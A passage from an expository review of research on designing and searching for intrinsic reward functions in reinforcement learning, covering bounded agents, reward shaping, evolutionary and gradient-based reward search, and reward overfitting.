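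The search is also only partly responsible for the reward for exploration, which Singh and colleagues say "emerges" from it. They included the recency feature because they expected systematic exploration to help, and Sorg says the features in these experiments came from intuition. The search could have given recency a zero or negative weight, so its large positive weight is a real result. But the search had only two features to choose from, so it could not show that recency was better than other possible rewards for exploration.

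The recency feature also acted as a memory of past actions, giving the agent information that the fitness-based agent lacked. A later experiment by Sorg suggests that this memory was essential. In a version of the world where one move in ten failed, Sorg adjusted the reward functions during the agents' lives. Agents performed poorly when their rewards had a separate value for every combination of observation and action but no information about the past. Adjusting recency-based rewards, however, clearly improved agents that planned more than one step ahead. Among agents that kept the fitness-based reward throughout, those that planned further ahead did worse than those that looked only one step ahead.

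## Why a reward that differs from fitness can win

In the boxes and worm experiments, agents collected more food when their reward depended on more than food. Sorg and colleagues' general explanation is that a different reward can make up for an agent's limits. An agent is bounded if its lifetime, memory, planning depth, model or learning algorithm keeps it from behaving optimally. The hidden-worm agent was bounded because it could not remember where it had already looked.

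### The argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A bounded agent with a fitness-based reward achieves less fitness than the best possible behavior would.
2. A different reward changes the agent's behavior.
3. At least one of the available changes brings more fitness.
4. Bounded agents therefore often do better with a reward that differs from fitness.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but whether a limit matters depends on the environment. For example, a planner that looks eight steps ahead is not limited in practice if nothing useful is farther away. The second premise fails for an agent that ignores reward, and for changes such as doubling every reward, which don't change how a planner ranks actions.

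The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Sorg concedes that this premise is not immediately obvious, because an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will generally be bad at maximizing others too. But the agent does not have to maximize the new reward well. It is scored on fitness, so the new reward wins if a poor attempt at collecting it produces more food than a poor attempt at collecting food.

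For agents that observe the full state and plan at least one step ahead, the third premise has a short proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the largest discounted total of fitness that any agent could expect after taking action a in state s, and let V*(s) be the value of the best action there. Now use the reward

$$r(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-V^{*}(s)$$

This reward is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. From any state it reaches, the agent can get zero from then on, so its options differ only in their immediate reward. It therefore picks the best action at any planning depth of one or more, even if its model of the environment is wrong. But the designer must already have solved the whole problem to write this reward down. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the same benefit a simple reward can bring when the designer knows far less.

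### Six types of agent

To make the claim precise, Sorg and colleagues define six agents that differ in their reward and in their other settings (everything else about the agent, such as its learning rate and planning depth).

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-based reward** | A | B | C |
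| **Best reward in the candidate set** | D | E | F |

Agent A is the usual product of reinforcement learning research. Agent E is the best that a designer with limited resources could hope to build. The definitions imply this ordering of expected fitness:

$$A\le B\le C\le F,\qquad A\le D\le E\le F,\qquad B\le E$$

Moving right or down the table only adds options, so the best option cannot get worse, provided the candidate set includes the fitness-based reward. The definitions do not determine whether B or D is better, because tuning the settings may help more or less than changing the reward.

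Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments E is strictly better than B, so even the best-tuned agent within the designer's limits would gain from a different reward. Their experiments compare A with an approximation of D because finding the best settings is intractable. Some of the difference they measure could therefore come from settings that a more careful designer would have improved. Sorg answers that one agent with fixed settings is itself a restricted set, so the experiments demonstrate the claim in principle. This is correct, but less useful to a designer who can change the settings.

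The 2010 paper also conjectures that E and F perform equally well, but "E" is almost certainly a misprint for "C". The paper's reason is that an unbounded agent can already maximize fitness with a fitness-based reward, and this does not apply to E, which is bounded. For instance, if the designer's limits allow no planning at all, a planning agent of type E moves at random whatever its reward, while F does not.

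Sorg's dissertation drops the left-hand column, gives the remaining four agents new letters, and states as fact, rather than conjecture, that the two unbounded agents (C and F in the original table) perform equally. This follows from the definitions. Without limits, the designer can choose any rule for turning past observations into actions, including the best one, and no reward can improve on that rule.

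### Planning depth when the worm is visible

If a better reward compensates for an agent's limits, its benefit should disappear when those limits do. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a version of the worm world where the agent could see the worm from anywhere. The agent therefore observed the full state, and its only remaining limit was its planning depth, which they varied from 0 to 9 steps.

The most distant worm is six moves away. Eating it takes a seventh step, and the reward comes on the eighth, when the agent acts while satiated. An agent that looks d steps ahead can therefore plan a route only to a worm at most d − 2 moves away. If the worm is farther away and the agent is rewarded only for eating, every action looks equally good, so the agent moves at random until it comes close enough.

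The candidate rewards were the same combinations of eating and inverse recency as in the hidden-worm experiment. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each depth, then compared the resulting reward with the fitness-based reward on new, longer runs.

At depth 0, the agent doesn't plan, so its reward doesn't affect its behavior. At depth 8 and above, the fitness-based reward already produced optimal behavior, so no other reward could do better. An optimal agent needs an average of 6.5 steps per worm when it starts from the top or bottom end and 6 when it starts from the middle, or about 0.158 worms per step overall.

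Between these extremes, the searched reward helped a great deal. The recency reward made the agent move through the corridors systematically until the worm came within planning range, and then the agent could plan a route to it. In some cases, an agent with the searched reward matched or beat one that used the fitness-based reward and looked two steps farther ahead. The largest gain in Sorg's chart is below 0.07 worms per step, less than half the optimal rate.

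Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, with the greatest benefit at some intermediate level. The two ends follow from the argument above. The size of the benefit in the middle depends on the features available to the search.

### A short life can reverse the best reward

A limited lifetime can favor a reward that ranks outcomes in the opposite order from fitness. Sorg shows this with a Q-learning agent in a 6 × 6 grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm to it uneaten. The agent learns to eat worms easily but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

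Sorg searched for the best reward function for agents with lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For lifetimes from about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best function gave a high reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish. These agents would have had time to learn to fish, but not enough time afterward to recover what they lost while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best function rewarded eating fish and penalized eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

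Agents with the best fitness-based reward switched to fishing only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. At longer lifetimes, the searched reward kept a roughly constant lead of about 450 units of fitness, equivalent to 450 fish. Its lead was small at lifetimes below 25,000 steps, so the winning reward's reversed ranking of worms and fish, though striking, added little fitness.

### Shaping rewards

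Designers had been adding extra rewards to speed up learning long before these experiments, and the practice had a known danger. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for riding toward it. There was no matching penalty for riding away from it, so the agent rode in circles.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives the following bonus for moving from s to s′:

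$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Leaving discounting aside, the agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and pays it back on the way down, so riding in a circle earns nothing. With discounting, the terms along an endless path cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves a particular task's optimal policies.

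Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that giving a Q-learning agent such a bonus has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values for every action in each state s. If one agent receives the bonus and another starts with the added values, the same experiences change both agents' Q-values by the same amount. Their Q-values for every action in state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), so both agents rank the actions identically and behave alike.

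Wiewiora's result also applies to the fitness-based baseline in the boxes experiment. In the step condition, the best fitness-based reward was 0.5 for eating and −0.01 for everything else, which is the same as 0.51 for eating plus −0.01 at every step. A constant potential of 1 produces this −0.01, since 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. The per-step penalty therefore has the same effect as starting every entry in the table 1 higher. So the winning reward beat a baseline that already included a simple form of shaping.

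Shaping cannot make a Q-learning agent explore permanently, because learning gradually replaces the initial values. It also could not have helped the hidden-worm agent overcome its mistaken model. When the agent makes its regular 16-move tour of the corridors and returns to where it began, the shaping rewards add up to zero, again leaving discounting aside, but the recency rewards add up to 16 × 0.927, or about 14.8, every time.

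Planners that look only a few steps ahead are a partial exception. Over d steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^{d}\,\Phi(s_d)-\Phi(s_0)$$

so shaping has the same effect as rating the state at the end of each plan. This can improve a short-sighted agent's behavior for its whole life. In fact, a fitness-based reward plus shaping with V* as the potential has an average value of Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the ideal reward from the proof above. But a potential that depends only on the current observation still gives no reason to search the corridors in turn, because, unlike the recency reward, it rates the three entrances the same way on every visit.

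### A parallel result in economics

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake. If evolution selects only for successful descendants, people could in principle care only about having them and work out that they need to eat.

In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success, such as surviving to reproduce, with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent sees only imperfect signals of p and q, from which it forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has a utility of y, which evolution can adjust. The agent accepts if y + δ is positive. The value of y that maximizes the chance of success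 satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,\right]=0$$

The agent should be indifferent between the two choices exactly when they are equally good on average. If its estimates are already right at the point where it is indifferent, the best y is zero, and pleasure in eating would only distort its decisions. Otherwise, some utility for eating itself improves the agent's chances.

In one of their examples, the agent observes p exactly, and p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal for q is pure noise with the same distribution as p, and the agent treats it as accurate. The condition becomes 1/6 − y/2 = 0, so the best y is 1/3. With no utility for eating, the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time. With y = 1/3, it succeeds about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for an agent that knows q. The utility for eating closes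 about 44 percent of the gap, even though the agent's estimate of q is no more accurate.

The best utility for an action thus corrects the agent's errors and need not reflect how valuable the action is. An agent that fully understands why eating matters needs no taste for food, however vital food is. Only errors in close decisions matter, because a small change in utility can change the choice there. Samuelson and Swinkels give a case in which the agent overestimates an option on average, yet does better with extra utility for choosing it. The large weight on recency in the hidden-worm experiment also partly corrected the agent's errors.

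They also consider why evolution would not simply improve the agent's beliefs, and answer that a preference is much easier to adjust. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favor them even though none of them know about vitamin A. Building that knowledge into a brain would take a far larger search, and bigger brains use more energy. Even the best single rule for interpreting signals would also usually leave errors for utility to correct, because signals are more reliable in some situations than in others.

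The model independently supports the argument of Sorg and colleagues because it involves no reinforcement learning. However, its agent makes a single decision and learns nothing, so the model does not cover rewards whose benefit comes from practice, such as the reward for opening boxes.

### "What", not "how"

Standard advice in reinforcement learning seems to forbid such rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), says that a reward should specify what the designer wants a robot to achieve, not how. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking the queen may learn to take pieces but lose the game. The circling bicycle is another example of this problem.

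Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, agree that this is good advice for a designer who adds rewards by intuition. But they reply that rewards containing knowledge of how to succeed can greatly increase fitness, and that they found theirs through an extensive search. For example, the search ruled out rewards that led agents to spend so much time opening boxes that they had too little left to eat.

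This reply is good but limited. The search checks each reward against fitness, which intuition alone does not, but it can reject only rewards that fail in the environments and lifetimes it includes. The fish experiment shows how much the choice of lifetime matters, because the reward that won for a life of 25,000 steps penalizes what the winner for 26,000 steps rewards.

### Improving the agent instead

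If the agent's limits are the problem, an obvious alternative to changing the reward is to remove those limits. In the worm world with a visible worm, planning eight steps ahead made searching for a reward unnecessary. When the worm was hidden, giving the agent a proper memory worked better than the best reward found. Changing the reward makes sense mainly when a better agent would take too many resources, and a fair comparison has to include the resources used to find the reward.

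In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) compared an agent that spends all its computing time planning with the fitness-based reward to one that spends part of that time looking for a better reward. Strong mitigation of an agent's limits requires the second agent to perform better when both have the same computing time per decision. Weak mitigation requires only that a reward improve performance, regardless of how much computation it took to find.

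The first test used a 5 × 3 grid with three corridors. Each corridor ended in a permanent supply of food worth 0.01 per meal, and one also held food worth 1, which moved to another corridor after each meal. The agents planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead and lived for 20,000 steps. When the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents did better by planning less deeply and using the time saved to search for a reward. With more time, they did better by planning more deeply with the fitness-based reward, and doing so at depth 11 was optimal.

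Bratman and colleagues found a similar crossover in a larger grid, where the agents planned by sampling possible futures. When the agents had a correct model from the start, searching for a reward helped only if they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When they had to learn the model, it helped at every time limit tested, partly because the rewards found by the search made them explore and so learn the model faster.

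These results show that searching for a reward can be worthwhile, but the first comparison was not quite even. The candidate rewards could include the agent's distance to the valuable food, while the fitness-based reward did not. Some of the advantage may have come from this extra information, which a designer could also have used to rate the states at the end of each plan. The larger grid provides better evidence because Bratman and colleagues replaced the distance there with a measure of the errors in the agent's own model.

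## Genetic programming, gradient ascent and evolution by birth and death

Changing an agent's reward is worthwhile only if finding the new reward takes less effort than improving the agent. Singh and colleagues found the rewards for their Q-learning agents by trying every combination from a limited set of values. If a reward function has n values and each has k choices, there are kⁿ candidates.

In the 2009 experiment with food and water, known as the hungry-thirsty world, the food and water lie in two corners of a 6 × 6 grid. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, but it cannot eat while thirsty. The reward function had only four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so the 3,240 candidates amount to about 7.5 choices per value. The winner gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04. It gave a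 fed agent 1 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not. The reward function in the boxes world had seven values. Trying 7.5 choices for each would have meant more than a million candidates, so the 54,000 that Singh and colleagues tested were a coarser sample. If the reward in the hungry-thirsty world also depended on the agent's square, it would have 144 values, and even two choices for each would give about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates.

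Each candidate also takes a lot of computation to score, because Barto and colleagues tested it over many lifetimes at every pair of learning and exploration rates. Later methods use the scores so far to decide which candidates to try next, which enumeration doesn't do.

### Reward functions as evolving programs

In genetic programming, an experimenter starts with a population of random computer programs and scores each one. The experimenter then creates the next generation from the better programs by changing them at random (mutation) and swapping pieces between two programs (crossover). In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used this method in the hungry-thirsty world. Each program received facts about the agent's situation and returned a number, which the agent used as its reward. The program's score was the fitness of agents that learned from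 its rewards across a range of environments.

Niekum chose PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language called Push. Push programs keep their values in stacks, or piles. A number goes on top of the pile, and an instruction such as "multiply" takes the top two numbers and puts back their product. An instruction that finds too few numbers does nothing, so almost any jumble of pieces still runs. This is useful because mutation and crossover produce many jumbles. A simple program of this kind (an invented example, not an evolved one) is

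$$\text{hungry}\quad -0.05\quad \times\quad \text{thirsty}\quad -0.4\quad \times\quad +$$

If yes is 1 and no is 0, an agent that is hungry and thirsty gets −0.05 from the first multiplication and −0.4 from the second, for a reward of −0.45. An agent that is hungry but not thirsty gets −0.05, so the thirst penalty is 0.4. A mutation could change this penalty to 0.37, a value that a coarse grid would skip, or replace "thirsty" with the agent's horizontal position.

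When the programs received only hunger and thirst, as in the 2009 search, the best evolved reward produced higher fitness than the best enumerated one. Niekum attributes this to the finer choice of values. Adding the agent's X and Y coordinates improved the result slightly. Food and water always lie in corners, though not always the same ones, so a reward that depends on position could steer a newborn agent away from the middle of the grid.

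Runs with four inputs lagged behind runs with two until about the tenth generation and then overtook them. Niekum also tried adding two or four distractors, random whole numbers from 0 to 4 that had nothing to do with the world, and these slowed progress relatively little. Evolution evidently handles extra inputs far better than enumeration does, at least in this small world. The curves may somewhat overstate evolution's performance, because they track the highest score so far, which rises partly through lucky measurements.

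In a longer paper from the same year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) name three classes of problem where searching for a reward might be particularly useful. In the first, the agent faces a distribution of environments, and the reward can capture what they have in common. In the second, the environment changes during the agent's life, which can make learned values obsolete while the reward still applies. In the third, the agent's lifetime is short, which leaves little time to learn values.

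The evidence is stronger for changing environments and short lives than for variety alone. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, writes in notes on Niekum and colleagues' paper that the gain was statistically significant but looked slight when the environment stayed the same throughout a life. It was larger in the other two cases. Langdon also says that the evolved program's output was added to the usual reward, and that the programs handled only decimal numbers. Push can in principle express any computable function, but these programs were closer to arithmetic formulas.

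### Following the slope of fitness

Evolution changes a reward at random and keeps what works. Dabney and Barto instead calculated which small change to each reward value would raise fitness, a method called gradient ascent. The calculation needs a learning agent whose behavior changes smoothly with its reward. An ε-greedy agent is unsuitable, because a tiny change in reward usually leaves its preferred action alone and occasionally switches it outright. They used an agent that chooses among actions with probabilities

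$$\pi_t(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q_t(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_t(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher values. The agent updates its table much as Q-learning does, but where Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, this agent averages the values of all next actions, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=(1-\alpha)Q_t(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big[R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_t(s_{t+1},a')\,Q_t(s_{t+1},a')\Big]$$

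Each step from reward to behavior is now differentiable. Raising one reward value by a small amount raises the matching table entry by α times that amount, which makes the action more likely. For example, if two actions have equal values and τ is 0.1, raising one value by 0.01 raises that action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.525. The sum in the update also spreads the change to the entries for earlier states.

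After each lifetime, Dabney and Barto worked backward from the last step to the first, multiplying these derivatives by the chain rule. This method is called backpropagation through time and is also used to train some neural networks. It gave them a direction in which to adjust all the reward values at once, and the next lifetime started with the adjusted reward.

They differentiated a stand-in for fitness, the sum of the entries in a second table that estimates future fitness the way Q estimates future reward. They maximized this sum because it gave a stronger signal than total fitness. The sum counts rarely visited states as heavily as common ones, so it is only a rough guide to how much an agent eats.

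Their first test used a three-room grid with a fixed goal. After 25 iterations, the learned reward performed as well as a shaping reward built from the optimal values, which took a separate 200,000-step run to compute. Using the optimal values themselves as the reward did worse than using random negative numbers, because the agents found a loop of squares with positive values and stayed in it. The ideal reward Q*(s, a) − V*(s) avoids this trap, since no loop can earn more than zero.

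### Gradient ascent against exhaustive search

The hungry-thirsty world was harder. With a random reward function, an agent is unlikely to eat at all in a reasonable time, and a lifetime with zero fitness provides no gradient to follow. After such a lifetime, Dabney and Barto changed the reward function by a random step that lowered the reward most for whatever the agent had done most often. The search took over 100 iterations but ran in minutes.

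Over a 70,000-step lifetime, the learned reward did slightly worse than both the exhaustive-search winner and a handwritten fitness-based reward that gave 1 for eating and −0.1 for everything else. Dabney and Barto tested all the rewards on the same sample of environments, so none could benefit from luckier positions of food and water. The experiment is good evidence that gradient ascent is fast, but weak evidence that it finds something a designer would miss. Dabney and Barto acknowledge that they had not yet tried a world where a handwritten reward would fail.

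In the boxes world, they ran the search for 30 lifetimes and tested the result in 30 sampled environments:

| Reward function | Total fitness | Per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, based on fitness | 11,847 | 395 |
| Best from exhaustive search | 13,374 | 446 |
| Learned by gradient ascent | 13,833 | 461 |

The totals are evidently sums over the 30 environments, because the single-lifetime chart's scale ends at 500. The learned reward's lead over exhaustive search is 3.4 percent, with no published margin of error. The comparison also favors the learned reward, because it was tuned for this agent, while the 2009 winner was tuned for a Q-learning agent.

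The two rewards reached similar totals, but agents with the learned reward started faster and settled at a lower average rate, because they did very well in some environments and failed to learn in others. Dabney and Barto explain that the search maximized total fitness, so a quick start in some environments made up for losses in others. The definition of an optimal reward function allows this trade-off.

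The form of the reward may have made the specialization easier. In the general version of their method, every state and action has its own reward value, so the reward can favor a particular corner of the grid. The candidate rewards from 2009 did not depend on the agent's position, so they could not do this.

Gradient ascent took far less computation than scoring every candidate. Thirty lifetimes of 10,000 steps come to 300,000 steps, and the backward calculation only slightly more than doubled the running time. Scoring 54,000 candidates over 200 lifetimes each would take 360,000 times as many steps. But gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, where every small change to the reward function makes it worse even though a very different one would be better. Dabney and Barto found more local optima as their worlds became more complex. Their gradients also tended to explode or vanish over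 long lifetimes, a familiar problem with backpropagation through time.

### Adjusting the reward within one life

Sorg and colleagues developed a gradient method that needs only a single lifetime. It applies to planning agents like the one in the worm world. Because planning turns a reward function into behavior, the method treats the numbers in the reward function as adjustable settings of the agent's policy.

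At each step, the agent plans with its current reward and picks an action, favoring those with higher planned values. The method then calculates how a small change in each reward parameter would have altered the probability of that action. It keeps a fading sum z of these calculations, so that recent actions count most. When fitness r arrives, the method adjusts the parameters θ:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\left(r_{t+1}z_{t+1}-\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

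After the agent eats, the update raises the parameters that made its recent actions more likely. The term with λ keeps the parameters from growing without limit. Sorg and colleagues proved that the parameters converge under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum, and the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

In a foraging world where one move in ten failed, agents that planned four steps ahead benefited from an adjusted reward. Agents that planned six steps ahead did equally well with the original fitness-based reward. This agrees with the earlier finding that a reward found by search stops helping once an agent can plan far enough ahead.

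The method uses the fitness signal throughout the agent's life, whereas the 2009 design uses fitness only to score a finished life. The signal adjusts the agent's reward, which affects its plan only indirectly. At a planning depth of zero, the agent simply prefers actions with higher rewards, so adjusting the reward changes its behavior directly, and the method becomes an existing algorithm for learning a policy directly from fitness.

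### Evolution without a fitness score

All of these searches need someone to define fitness. Like Ackley and Littman, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) did not use a fitness score. Their paper, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, studies how rewards for eating and moving might evolve.

The agents are disks that push themselves around a walled two-dimensional world and eat food by touching it. A meal adds one unit of energy. An agent uses energy at every step, and uses more when it moves, so it has to eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps. The chance of dying rises with age and hunger, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. A parent gives 40 percent of its energy to its child.

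The child also inherits its parent's reward function, which has two weights:

$$r_t=w_{\text{food}}\,n_t+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

Here n is the number of food items just eaten and |a| is the strength of the movement. Each weight changes a little at birth, with an occasional large jump, and then stays fixed for life. Children inherit no behavior, so each starts with a random neural network and learns from its inherited reward by a standard deep-learning algorithm. A run began with 50 agents and weights near zero, and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

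Kanagawa and Doya changed the density of the food by resizing the world and changed its distribution by clustering the food. In one version, the cluster moved to the next corner each time the population had eaten 1,000 items.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Evolved weight for food | Evolved weight for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
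| Larger, with sparser food | 5,718 | Positive | Either sign, somewhat lower than baseline |
| Smaller, with denser food | 120,668 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
| Food clustered at the center | 74,318 | Little change from the start | Little change from the start |
| Food cluster that moves | 6,794 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The positive weight for food appeared without anyone defining food as the goal. A negative weight for movement makes sense because it saves energy. The strongly positive weights for movement were surprising because they make adults waste energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that rewarding movement helps the young, which would otherwise have no reason to move before their first meal. The reward would then work somewhat like the one for neglected actions in the worm world.

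They conclude that too much food can stop rewards from evolving, because even agents with poor rewards survive. More simply, the weights may have stayed near zero partly because they had few chances to change. Weights change only at birth, and agents in the small world lived 19 times as long as those in the baseline, so a baseline run covers about 1,600 average lifetimes and a small-world run of the same length only about 85. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would separate the two explanations.

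The effect of moving the food is also uncertain. Three of the five baseline runs already ended with negative weights for movement. If the true chance of that outcome were 60 percent in both worlds, all five runs with the moved food would still end that way about 8 percent of the time.

Other experiments added poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy, or poisonous food, which took energy away. The reward weight for normal food was again reliably positive. The weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs, so those agents were rewarded for eating something that harmed them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that one important reward evolves reliably while the lesser ones drift. Selection in this world was apparently too weak to correct reward weights that did little harm.

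Making life harder would strengthen selection, but it could easily wipe out the population. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy used by movement, all ten test populations died out within about a million steps. An experimenter who does without a fitness score still has to choose the rules of energy, birth and death, and a population may learn nothing or die out if those rules are slightly wrong.

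A follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), adds predators that gain 6 to 10 units of energy from each catch. It also includes a control world with pitfalls in place of predators, to separate the effect of being hunted from that of danger in general. Prey that fall into a pitfall lose 10 units, at least half of the 10 to 20 they need to keep in reserve.

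### Rewards that mothers revise

Mutations in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation are random, but *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) uses experience to guide changes to the rewards. Its agents, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world with edible plants. They get reward for eating, reproducing and collecting or exchanging various items, and a penalty for pain. They all share one policy, which keeps learning from their combined experience.

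Each Ent inherits the weights on these rewards from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each type to expect by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the algorithm compares the reward it has collected with these expectations. The child inherits a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation for each type that exceeded them, and a lower weight and expectation for each type that fell short. The weight on pain is the only one that stays fixed.

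By itself, this rule would amplify any habit, good or bad, so its usefulness depends on which Ents become mothers. Bailey tested this with coins, which are useless but initially earned as much reward as a unit of food. The population could survive while collecting coins when no more than 30 appeared every 10 seconds. At constant rates of 50 or more, the Ents spent so much time on coins that the population always died out.

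In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins to well past the fatal level. All 80 populations with fixed reward weights died out, including those that kept learning and those whose bodily traits could evolve. Learning only delayed the collapse, because it made the Ents better at earning the same rewards. With revised weights and no bodily evolution, 18 of 22 populations survived. Ents that ignored coins had more children, so they supplied most of the revisions, and the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

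Combining the two kinds of inheritance did not help. When bodily traits evolved as well, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower increase in coins, but none of 12 survived the faster one.

Bailey then gave the coins direct effects. When they supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations, while the weight on ordinary food fell. When they were mildly poisonous, their weight dropped to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger, none of 12 populations survived, but that test also used the faster increase, so the strength of the poison may not be the only reason.

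Ents could also come to value something new. Bailey trained a population in a world without coins and set the weight on coins to nearly zero. The Ents ignored coins that were useless, but when beneficial coins appeared, the weight climbed to its maximum over about 15,000 seconds.

These experiments show that a population can escape a harmful reward if its reward weights can change, but not that the mothers' experience was necessary. Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's agents, none of the test populations inherited weights with random mutations, and selection alone might have removed the taste for coins, perhaps more slowly.

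### Cost, range and readability

The methods differ in how much computation they need, what kinds of reward they can express, and how easily a person can understand the result.

| Method | Cost | What the reward can express | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Many lifetimes for every combination of values | A few features, at preset values | A short table |
| Genetic programming | Many lifetimes for each program in each generation | Formulas over all the inputs | A program |
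| Gradient ascent over lifetimes | One lifetime and a backward pass per iteration | Up to one value for every state and action | A list of numbers, possibly long |
| Online gradient ascent | A small calculation at each step of one life | Weights on chosen features, or one value for every observation and action | Numbers that keep changing |
| Birth and death | A whole population; 10 to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor in Kanagawa and Doya's case | Weights on chosen features | A spread of weights across the population |
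| Revision by mothers | A whole population that learns continuously | Weights on chosen features | Weights that shift with the environment |

Gradient ascent takes the least computation to find a single good reward function, if the agent's learning is differentiable and the starting reward produces at least some fitness. Genetic programming requires neither condition. It uses only the score the agent gets with each reward, so it also works with ε-greedy agents. Simulations of birth and death are a poor choice for a designer who already knows the goal, because the population may settle on rewards that merely allow it to survive. They are better suited to studying how rewards could have arisen in animals.

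Reward functions tend to become harder to read as the range of possible rewards grows. The thirst penalty is easy to see in a table with four values, but a table with a separate value for every state and action in the hungry-thirsty world would have 864 (36 squares × 4 bodily conditions × 6 actions). Sorg and colleagues proved that a reward with a separate value for every observation and action can make a planner follow any policy it could have followed without planning, however bad its model. Such a reward may amount to a list of instructions for each situation rather than a general preference.

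Evolved programs can be more compact, but they often accumulate pieces that have no effect on the output. Two recent systems use language models to edit the programs. *R^2E* (2026) has a model combine parts of the two best reward functions and instructs it to tie each part to a clear behavior, such as approaching a goal or moving smoothly. *Habitats* (2026) has a model plan each new generation of reward programs from a report on how well the agents learn and how much their behavior varies. It instructs the model to propose simpler rewards if the report indicates that the agents are struggling.

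## Whether a winning reward works for other learners and other worlds

Each search described so far chose a reward for one kind of learner in one set of environments. That reward might stop working if the designer changes the learner, for example by raising its learning rate, or moves it to a different world. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ranked thousands of reward functions, and the ranking changed almost completely when they used a different learner in the same world. Sorg and colleagues moved a learner between two similar worlds without changing it, and the rewards they had found worked nearly as well as before.

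### Reward overfitting

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. The reward function takes the place of the model, and "learning contexts" take the place of the examples. A learning context is a combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M be the true measure of success, which plays the role of fitness. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁, taken from a wider range D, if there is another reward function r₂ for which

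$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_1]>\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_2]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_1]<\mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_2]$$

So r₁ beats r₂ in the contexts on which the designer chose it, but loses to r₂ across the wider range.

An optimal reward function is defined for a particular agent, so it may not suit other agents. This overfitting does no harm if the designer never changes the agent. Booth and colleagues are more concerned about researchers who compare several algorithms using one shared reward. If someone tuned that reward for one of the algorithms, the comparison favors that algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learner.

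One test for overfitting used a modified hungry-thirsty world, on grids of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 squares. As in the original, food and water lie in different corners and a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. It trains over thousands of 200-step episodes instead of living one long life. Its success is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

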